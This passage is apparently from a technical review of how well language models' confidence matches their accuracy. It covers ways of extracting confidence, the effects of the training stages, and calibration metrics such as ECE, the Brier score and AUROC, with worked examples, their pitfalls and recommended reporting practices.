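# Calibration of language-model confidence across capability levels and training stages

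## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. People act on the answers of such models, some of which are wrong, so a model's confidence should indicate how likely each answer is to be right. Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 that we treat as the model's probability that its answer is right. A model is calibrated when this number matches the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. Meteorologists have long judged rain forecasts the same way. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain.

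A language model is calibrated at 70% confidence if 70 of every 100 answers it gives at that confidence are right. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident. Full calibration requires Pr(right | confidence = p) = p for every confidence level p that the model uses. A single answer cannot confirm or refute calibration, because it is either right or wrong.

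Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the converse point with two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one model is less confident when it is wrong, users know which of its answers to check, but they can't distinguish the other model's errors from its correct answers. Strictly, that advantage comes from discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), which calibration alone does not provide.

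Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. It is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, is 0.5, the level expected by chance. The second gives 0.95 to 60 answers, 57 of them right, and 0.325 to the other 40, 13 of them right. It is also calibrated, and its AUROC is about 0.86. The third gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, so it separates them perfectly, but its average confidence is almost 29 points above its accuracy. With enough graded answers, one could correct the third model's confidence by mapping its scores to more accurate ones, but no such mapping would help the first model separate right answers from wrong ones, because all its scores are the same.

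### Where the number comes from

Unlike a forecaster, who gives probabilities as part of the job, a language model ordinarily produces only text, so anyone who wants a confidence estimate has to extract one.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to read the token probability. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options, such as whether the first US president was Barack Obama, George Washington or Michael Jackson, and read off the probability of each letter. Free text is harder because an answer spans several tokens. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product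 is 0.216, and the cube root of that is 0.6. The result still mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the phrasing. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them although they are the same answer.

Token probability also depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question sets, keeping every answer fixed and varying only the preceding text. The answers' average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt.

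One way to avoid the phrasing problem is to ask the model whether its answer is true, instead of using the probability of the answer's words. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model the question again with its own proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and used the probability of "(A)" as the confidence, which they call P(True). This is still a token probability, but it is the probability of one fixed token, however long the answer is.

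Stated confidence is simpler because one just asks the model for a number. The full prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model the question and its own response, and requires a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). Other researchers request the answer and the probability together. Both approaches work on any system that accepts text, whereas 16 of the 27 methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares need access to the model's internals and so work only on open models.

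Sampled confidence needs no such access either. One asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and takes the share of answers that agree in meaning with the most common one. If eight of ten answers give 1961 as someone's year of birth, the sampled confidence is 0.8. Under the definition in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), "August 4, 1961" agrees with "1961". But the answers can agree and still be wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared signals on 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three further samples, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. These counts are tiny, but it is plausible that a model with a misconception will often repeat it when asked again.

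Finally, a model can express confidence through its behaviour, by hedging ("I think", "probably") or abstaining (declining to answer). Researchers usually measure hedging by having a second model rate how decisive the wording sounds. This rating can be lower or higher than sampled confidence. In an example from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 had to choose a way to bring on a sneeze. Its repeated answers agreed and were correct (look into sunlight), but phrases such as "not completely confident" greatly lowered its decisiveness rating. *MetaFaith* (2025) has the opposite case, in which an answer from GPT-4o mini had the highest possible decisiveness rating but low sampled confidence. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, leading models typically score only 0.5 to 0.7 on a common measure of how well wording follows sampled confidence, where 0.5 means no relation.

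### One legal question, four readings

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied several of these methods to a single output in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. They asked QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers, whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier court holding. It correctly answered "No". The confidence of its reasoning was 0.676 when scored from token probabilities, 0.726 when the score also used the model's hidden states (its internal activations), and 0.880 when measured by resampling the reasoning steps and counting how often the new text agreed with the old. The decisiveness of the wording was 0.565.

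Some of that spread comes from how the figures are calculated. All four are averages over reasoning steps, and the token score is also rescaled, so none of them directly estimates the probability that "No" is right. But researchers use such figures as confidences, and here the choice of figure determines whether the model looks fairly sure or close to undecided. On another question, about where a character in a story would look for a logbook, the same model reached a wrong answer in three short steps with a sampled confidence of 1.000.

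A model's stated confidence and its P(True) can still disagree when averaged over many questions. On the trivia set of Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash was right 91% of the time. Its stated confidence was off by an average of about 3 points, but its P(True) averaged only 0.776, which is clearly underconfident. Calling a model "well calibrated" is therefore not very informative without naming the kind of confidence.

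A user ordinarily sees only the signals in the text: the wording, any refusal, and a stated number if the user asked for one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the same is true of a program that consumes the model's output. Some information may also be lost between the chain of thought and the final answer. In the legal example, the chain of thought included the remark "I'm uncertain because the absence of prior case details makes it speculative", but the explanation in the final answer sounded much more certain.

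In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models' internal confidence (token probability for multiple choice, P(True) for short answers) distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for readers given the default explanations. Longer explanations raised readers' trust but didn't make them any better at spotting errors. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all old by now, so the exact figures may not carry over, but readers still judge answers by the prose.

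### The stages of training

A model's confidence, of whatever kind, is a product of its training, which proceeds in stages. The usual order is this:

1. Pretraining maximises the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token in an enormous body of text, and the result is a base model.
2. Instruction tuning maximises the same kind of probability on example requests and good replies.
3. Preference training makes the model likelier to produce replies that people, or a reward model that imitates their judgements, prefer.
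4. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers maximises the reward for final answers that a program can verify, such as the solution to a maths problem.
5. Distillation minimises the difference between the output of a student model and that of a teacher model.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the first four training stages for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained further on selected text, much of it mathematics and code. The reasoning version then went through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Preference training used DPO, which directly raises the probability of a chosen reply relative to a rejected one. The main alternative, RLHF, uses reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. The preferences need not come from people. In the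 DPO experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the chosen replies were the correct training labels, and the rejected ones were wrong labels drawn at random or, for some tasks, an empty reply.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers works differently from the stages that imitate text. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how, for Olmo 3, one part of the system generates attempts and another uses them to update the model. GRPO, a common algorithm, rates each attempt as good or bad relative to other attempts at the same question.

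Developers vary the training recipe. Ettinger and colleagues also released Olmo 3 models that skip the middle stages and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts for mathematics, coding and other fields, each by instruction tuning and then GRPO, and merging them by distillation. During distillation, the student generates its own text and is trained to minimise the reverse KL divergence from its teachers, which penalises it most for favouring continuations to which the teachers assign low probability. None of these objectives, in its standard form, scores the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation still affect confidence, though not all in the same way.

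### Capable at what?

A language model can be strong on one test and weak on another, so there is no single scale from weak to strong on which to find where calibration is worst. In tests by Gani and colleagues, QwQ-32B correctly answered 87% of the olympiad-style maths problems in AIME, 47% of the graduate-level questions in SuperGPQA, and 11% of the expert questions in HLE.

Parameter count is not enough to rank models by capability, and a ranking by benchmark score can depend on the benchmark. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3.1 Think with the older Olmo 2 Instruct, both with 32 billion parameters. The newer model scores 78.1% on the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 0.9% for the older one. But the older model scores higher on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, with 37.2% compared with 30.9%.

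"Mid-capability" therefore has to mean that a system gets a middling share of a given task right, regardless of its size. The cutoffs are a matter of choice, but they should account for guessing, since random guessing scores about 25% on a four-option test. The label also goes out of date as a model's successors improve.

Calibration especially depends on the task, because a model's accuracy on the task limits how far its confidence can err in each direction. A model that is right 11% of the time can be overconfident by up to 89 points but underconfident by at most 11. QwQ-32B's sampled confidence, averaged over reasoning steps, was 0.787 on AIME, somewhat below its accuracy there. On HLE, which is much harder, its confidence fell only to 0.700, about 59 points above its accuracy.

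### What depends on the number

People tend to act on answers that sound sure and double-check those that sound hesitant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite legal research, where models have referred to nonexistent court decisions without any sign of doubt. Hedging on everything is no better, since users soon learn to ignore the hedges. In a chain of programs, the model's expressed confidence can determine whether the system runs the next step, asks a person, or stops, and a confident error early in the chain affects every step after it.

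Suppose that checking an answer costs $1 and always catches an error, and that acting on a wrong answer costs $10. A program should then check whenever confidence is below 0.9. If the model reports 0.95 on answers that are right only 70% of the time, the program skips the check and loses an average of $3 per answer instead of $1. Developers offer little help to anyone setting such a threshold. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Decisions based on a threshold are also sensitive to how the confidence question is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded their question without changing its meaning, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8, which would have changed a working system's decisions about those answers.

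## How is calibration measured, and what can the numbers hide?

Anyone who sets a confidence threshold needs to know whether answers above it are right as often as the threshold implies. Checking this requires a confidence level for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. Researchers summarize hundreds of these pairs in a few numbers, each of which leaves out some information.

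A small example can illustrate all of these measures. A model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.90, and 42 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.60, and 22 of those are right. Its overall accuracy is therefore 64%.

### The standard measures

A reliability diagram shows the data most directly. It groups answers into bins by similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Both points in the example are below the diagonal, one at 0.90 confidence and 70% accuracy and the other at 0.60 and 55%. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace these diagrams back to tables of rain forecasts from 1920.

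The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, where each bin counts in proportion to its number of answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. The example gives 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

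ECE has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Signed overconfidence does:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

In the example, overconfidence is 0.78 − 0.64 = 0.14, the same as the ECE, because both bins err in the same direction. If half of a model's answers had a confidence of 0.90 and half had 0.50, and 70% of each half were right, its overconfidence would be zero but its ECE would be 0.20. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows that ECE can never be smaller than the absolute value of the overconfidence. Any difference between them comes from bins that err in opposite directions.

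The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence c and its outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − z_i)²

A right answer at 0.90 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The 100 answers add up to 25, so the Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

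Because the Brier score responds to several things at once, it helps to split it into parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. In a bin where every answer has confidence p and a share q of them is right, the mean squared difference is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging over all bins, with w_b for each bin's share of the answers and a for overall accuracy, gives:

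Brier = Σ_b w_b (conf_b − acc_b)² − Σ_b w_b (acc_b − a)² + a(1 − a)

- The first sum is miscalibration, which forecasters call reliability. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.0025 = 0.025.
- The second is resolution, which measures how far the bins differ in accuracy. It is 0.6 × 0.0036 + 0.4 × 0.0081 = 0.0054, and it lowers the score.
- The last term is outcome variance, which depends only on accuracy. It is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304.

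The total is 0.25 again. A model that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.64 would have scored 0.2304, so this model's two levels of confidence gave it a worse score than that single level would have. The split is exact only if all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. Otherwise, the spread within bins makes the total differ slightly from the ordinary score, as *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) points out.

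AUROC measures discrimination. One takes every possible pair of a right answer and a wrong answer and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence. A tie counts as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The example has 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 756 of them and the same confidence in 1,152, so the AUROC is 1,332 / 2,304, or about 0.58, only slightly better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, and Shen proves that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged. Such a rescaling can therefore greatly reduce ECE without making errors any easier to spot.

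### Accuracy alone can improve the score

ECE and the Brier score are risky for comparing models of different accuracy. Consider three systems that attach a confidence of 0.95 to every answer, whatever the question:

| Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

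In one sense, the third system is far better calibrated than the first, because its users can expect close to 95% of its answers to be correct when it reports 0.95. But this is because it makes fewer mistakes, and its confidence is no more informative about which answers are wrong. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* gives the general rule that if every answer has confidence q and the accuracy is a, then ECE = |a − q|.

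An always-certain model, with q = 1, has an ECE of 1 − a, which is also the maximum overconfidence possible at accuracy a. ECE itself can be higher. A model that gave its right answers a confidence of 0 and its wrong ones a confidence of 1 would have an ECE of 1 at any accuracy. But when every bin is overconfident, ECE equals overconfidence, so it cannot exceed 1 − a either. We should therefore expect ECE to fall somewhat as models improve on a benchmark, even if nothing about their confidence changes.

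The Brier score also depends on accuracy through the variance of the outcome. Weather forecasters predicting the same rain all face the same variance, but when the outcome is whether a model's own answer is right, the variance depends on how often that model is right. It is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. A mid-capability model therefore starts from a worse baseline than a very strong or very weak one.

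*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* tested how much this matters in practice. Its researchers compared smaller and larger versions of three open model families, and models with and without extended reasoning, on five question sets. Across 40 averages, each for one pair of models on one question set, the accuracy gap and the ECE gap had a correlation of −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). The researchers then compared the same models in three ways that control for accuracy:

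- Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Typically about 78% of the questions remain.
- Distribution alignment keeps every answer but reweights one model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's.
- Candidate alignment has both models rate the same pool of answers, which includes each model's own.

Applied to the table above, distribution alignment reweights the 90% system's answers to bring its accuracy down to 60%. Each right answer gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 and each wrong one 0.4/0.1. The system's ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.35, the same as the 60% system's.

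At least one of the three methods reversed the ranking by ECE in about 72% of 120 comparisons. This count is generous because a reversal by any one method was enough. Individually, the methods reversed between 0% and 53% of rankings between small and large models, depending on the setting, and up to 65% of rankings between models with and without extended reasoning. Most of these reversals don't look like noise. When the researchers resampled the data, the raw and controlled gaps kept opposite signs with a median probability of 92%.

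However, a reversal doesn't mean that the raw ranking was wrong. A model that always gives 0.90 confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Reweighting its answers to 60% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.30, while a weaker model that always gives 0.60 and is right 60% of the time keeps its ECE of zero. The stronger model scores worse only because the reweighting counts it as wrong more often than it is. The controlled comparison is useful for seeing how confident two models are when they are wrong, but the raw figure is better for judging whether users can rely on a model's confidence.

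### Low error with little information

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) applied temperature scaling, a one-number correction, to the token probabilities of the Jais model. The resulting ECE was small, but nearly every answer had a confidence close to the model's average accuracy, and the AUROC was only 0.579 to 0.600.

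ECE can also fail to distinguish signals of very different quality. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, and a signal from the model's internals. The researchers preregistered a prediction that ECE would rank agreement first and stated confidence last. The three ECE values were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close together to support any ranking. Yet agreement had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. The figures for each signal come from somewhat different questions, so the comparison is imperfect.

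A reliability diagram can also fail to show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a model that answers questions about images was 99% accurate on clear pictures. Its stated and internal confidences both stayed between 0.8 and 1.0, close to the diagonal, but the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.92 for the internal one. Under the worst simulated low light, the ECE of the stated confidence rose to 0.650. The researchers attribute such swings mainly to changes in accuracy, because the stated confidence hardly varied.

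AUROC can be misleading too. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated a confidence score that ignores the answer and depends only on how hard the question is. The score had a perfect ECE, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. If the chance of success were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, the expected Brier score and AUROC would be about the same (1/6 and 5/6). Such a score can identify the questions on which a model is likely to fail, but it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence.

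AUROC depends on the mix of questions. A benchmark may contain both easy and hard questions for a mid-capability system but almost only easy ones for a stronger system. The mid-capability system could then have the higher AUROC just because easy and hard questions are easier for it to tell apart. A very accurate model's AUROC may also be based on only a handful of wrong answers.

### Bins and small samples

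ECE depends on where the bin boundaries are. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.82 to 50 answers, 46 of which are right, and 0.88 to another 50, 39 of which are right. A single bin from 0.80 to 0.90 has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 85%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.85 gives an ECE of 0.10, because the model is underconfident by 10 points in the lower half and overconfident by 10 in the upper half.

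Models often state their confidence in round numbers, which complicates binning. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), non-reasoning chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their confidence reports on one question set, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. With ten bins of equal width, common values such as 0.80 and 0.90 fall exactly on the boundaries, so the calibration score can depend on which side the software puts them.

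ECE behaves even more strangely without bins, because a change in confidence too small for any user to notice can raise it sharply. If 100 answers all have a confidence of 0.70 and 70 are right, the ECE is zero. If the confidence of the right answers then rises to 0.701 and that of the wrong ones falls to 0.699, every answer at 0.701 is right and every answer at 0.699 is wrong. Grouped by exact value, the answers now have an ECE of about 0.42.

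Small samples inflate binned ECE, even for a perfectly calibrated model. In a bin of ten answers with a confidence of 0.70, seven should be right on average, but often six or eight will be. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.11 between accuracy and confidence in this bin, compared with about 0.01 if the bin held 1,000 answers. ECE uses absolute values, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. All else being equal, a model that uses many levels of confidence will therefore have a higher ECE, because each of its bins contains fewer answers.

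Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 equal-width bins each time. Binned ECE was systematically large. Using bins with equal numbers of answers reduced the bias, as did estimating the chance gap and subtracting it. They also proposed using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They then used both this measure and the standard one to choose between three corrections for each of ten image classifiers. The choices made with their measure matched those made with a reference estimate for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three for the standard measure.

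Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced SmoothECE, which doesn't use bins. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages outcome minus confidence over all the answers, giving the most weight to those with confidence close to that point. It then adds up the sizes of these averages across the scale. The result depends on the width of the smoothing, but users don't have to choose it. More smoothing never increases the result, so there is exactly one width at which the result equals the width, and that value is the SmoothECE. Tiny changes in confidence, such as from 0.70 to 0.701, barely affect SmoothECE. In one of the paper's illustrations, SmoothECE is 0.138 and ECE with 15 bins is 0.161.

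SmoothECE isn't always the best choice. Błasiok and Nakkiran themselves say that one bin per value is reasonable when a forecaster uses only a few values, as language models often do when stating their confidence. Smoothing also doesn't make confidence informative. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) argues that SmoothECE keeps the major drawbacks of ECE, and proposes a measure based on how useful the confidence is for decisions. However, in initial tests on image classifiers, Chidambaram et al. (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, found that binned ECE stayed close to their own smoothed version. The flaws of binned ECE may therefore matter little in some settings, though this is less clear for language models tested on a few hundred questions.

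### One answer or repeated attempts

The measures so far compare confidence with whether a single answer is right. But language models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes this kind of calibration, which it calls response calibration, from capability calibration. Capability calibration compares confidence with the model's expected accuracy on the question, meaning the share of attempts that would be right if the model answered it indefinitely many times. Expected accuracy differs from sampled confidence, which measures how many answers agree, whether or not they are right.

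Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. For capability calibration, the ideal confidence is 0.6, whichever answer the model gives. For one particular answer, the ideal is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a model that could recognise its failed attempts would get closer to that ideal than one that always reported 0.6.

Yang and colleagues prove a simple relation between the two Brier scores:

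capability Brier = expected response Brier − average variance of correctness

Suppose the model gives a confidence of 0.9 on this problem, which it answers correctly with probability 0.6. Its expected response score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, and the variance of correctness is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The difference, 0.09, is the capability score, which is the squared distance between 0.9 and 0.6. A confidence of 0.6 would have a capability score of zero but an expected response score of 0.24. The relation assumes one confidence per question, fixed before the answer is known, so it does not directly cover a confidence that changes with the answer, such as the usual form of P(True).

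The variance across repeated attempts is greatest for questions that a model solves half the time. A model with 50% accuracy might have a 50% chance on every question, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated attempts at each question.

Yang and colleagues estimated expected accuracy from 100 answers per question, which keeps the standard error to at most 5 percentage points but takes a lot of compute. Among trivia questions that Olmo 3 7B Instruct got wrong in a single sample, the estimated success rates ranged from 0 to 1, so one failure is weak evidence about what a model can do.

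Response calibration is useful for deciding whether to act on a particular answer, while capability calibration is useful for deciding which model to ask or how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Yang and colleagues predicted this chance for 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B on a set of competition maths problems. The mean squared error was 0.154 when they used the verdict on a single answer as p, and 0.013 when they used a small classifier based on the model's hidden states before it answered.

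If a model's confidence equals its success rate on every question, it is calibrated for capability and therefore also over single responses. The reverse is not always true. A model that always gives its average accuracy is calibrated over single responses, but not for capability if the questions differ in difficulty. By contrast, the simulated score in *Calibration Is Not Enough* is ideal for capability calibration because it gives the exact chance of success on each question, but it is useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

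### What developers publish

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no published calibration figures for nine model families: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Olmo 3. All nine reports contain results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. Most benchmarks already score answers as right or wrong, so developers would only need to record the model's confidence as well. The earlier GPT-4 report was an exception, and it documented how RLHF affected that model's calibration.

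Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say their review is illustrative rather than exhaustive and may have missed isolated cases. They attribute the lack of calibration reporting to convention, since existing measures already work for multiple-choice questions, short answers, maths and code. Calibration is harder to measure for open-ended writing, because many different texts can be acceptable and it is unclear what the confidence should refer to. They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, and they want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in method.

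### What a fair comparison has to report

A fair comparison between weak and strong models requires each model's accuracy and the number of questions alongside its ECE. Accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be, and the number of questions affects how much of the ECE could be due to chance. The accuracy itself also needs checking. Shen used a version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A model that always chose the first letter would have had perfect accuracy. After he shuffled the options, that strategy scored 24.8%.

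Researchers should report how they obtained each confidence value, including any prompt wording, and whether it refers to one response or to the chance of solving the question. They should also report the share of answers that had a usable confidence value. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in Shen's study, provided one for only 71.6% of its answers. Leaving out the rest can distort a comparison, particularly if weaker models fail to follow the format on the questions they are least likely to answer correctly.

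Evaluations of a model's confidence should report at least signed overconfidence, ECE with its bins and an error interval, and AUROC. The Brier score is more useful when split into its three parts, because one of them, outcome variance, changes with accuracy. A reliability diagram should show how many answers each point represents. Mean confidence, reported separately for right and wrong answers, is easy to add and very informative here. For the three systems that always give 0.95, both means would be 0.95 at every level of accuracy.

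Finally, the raw comparison should be reported with one that controls for accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* recommends distribution alignment as the default because it uses every answer, and instance alignment as a check. The two methods agreed on whether to reverse the raw ranking in 79% of cases. When they disagree, which model appears better calibrated depends on the method used.

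## Why are pretrained models often calibrated, and does size matter?

Base models are well calibrated on many kinds of question when their confidence is measured from token probabilities or repeated samples, even though pretraining never scores their confidence in their answers. Asking a base model to state its confidence as a number works poorly, as early experiments for *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* confirmed. The best-developed explanation for the good calibration is that a gap between confidence and accuracy raises the ordinary training loss, so training tends to close the gap.

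### How a calibration gap raises the loss

The pretraining loss, known as cross-entropy or log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, illustrate their theory with a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Here confidence means the total probability of the model's favourite answer, in all its phrasings. The numbers work out as follows:

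1. The part of the average loss that depends on how the model splits its probability between the favourite answer and everything else is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3), or about 0.696.
2. Suppose the model lowers the favourite to 60% on all these questions, by multiplying the probability of each of its phrasings by 6/7. Everything else rises from 30% to 40%.
3. The same part of the loss is now −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.673.
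4. Going further makes things worse again. At 50% it would be 0.693.

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, so it should produce this correction if the correction is easy to learn. The model only has to lower the probability slightly whenever it assigns 70% to its top answer. It can do this without the extra knowledge needed to identify which 40% of those answers are wrong.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the link between calibration and loss is exact. Let p(z | x) be the probability that the model gives reply z to question x, and let y be the reference answer. A function B sorts replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to the same class. The confidence c(x) is the total probability of the likeliest class, k*:

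c(x) = max_k Σ_{z: B(z) = k} p(z | x)

The model is calibrated if Pr(B(y) = k* | c(x) = c) = c at every confidence level c. Now consider any rule τ that assigns each confidence level an adjustment between −1 and 1. Applying the rule produces a changed model:

p_τ(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) × exp(τ(c(x))) if B(z) = k*, and ∝ p(z | x) otherwise

The theorem states that the original model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such rule lowers its expected loss:

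E[−log p(y | x)] ≤ E[−log p_τ(y | x)] for every τ

This follows from the derivative of the loss. Suppose a model answers a group of questions with confidence c and gets a fraction a of them right. Increasing the adjustment slightly changes the average loss on those questions at the rate c − a. In the example that rate is 0.10, so a small decrease lowers the loss. The rate is zero only when confidence equals accuracy. A more general version of the theorem covers imperfect models, which are close to calibrated exactly when such rules could lower their loss only slightly.

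### When the correction is easy to learn

The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches this state. To argue that it does, Nakkiran and colleagues rely on two further steps, which they have only partly proved. They assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, and they argue that this particular improvement is easy if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing.

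This condition is needed because a language model writes one token at a time. To make the answer "Paris" less likely, it may have to change the probability of its first token, which might only be "The" or "It". It therefore needs an internal estimate of what answer its reply will give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such estimates at each point in the reply, a small circuit can compute the corrected next-token probabilities. The model only has to estimate what it will answer, whether or not that answer is right.

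The condition is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much less plausible for a hard maths problem that the model solves by chain of thought, because the answer depends on reasoning the model has yet to write. The theory also doesn't guarantee calibration after further training with reinforcement learning or DPO, since those methods optimise something other than log loss.

The theory has two more limits. First, the test questions must resemble the pretraining text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Second, the theory covers only the confidence in the top answer, because correcting the probabilities of all possible answers at once would take a family of rules too large for a model to learn efficiently.

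The same reasoning may explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident. Their developers care about classification errors and often continue training after the loss on new images has begun to rise, whereas developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

### The test on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on base and fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Every prompt included five worked examples. They computed sampled confidence from 50 replies per question, drawn at the model's own probabilities, and marked a question as right if the most common answer was right.

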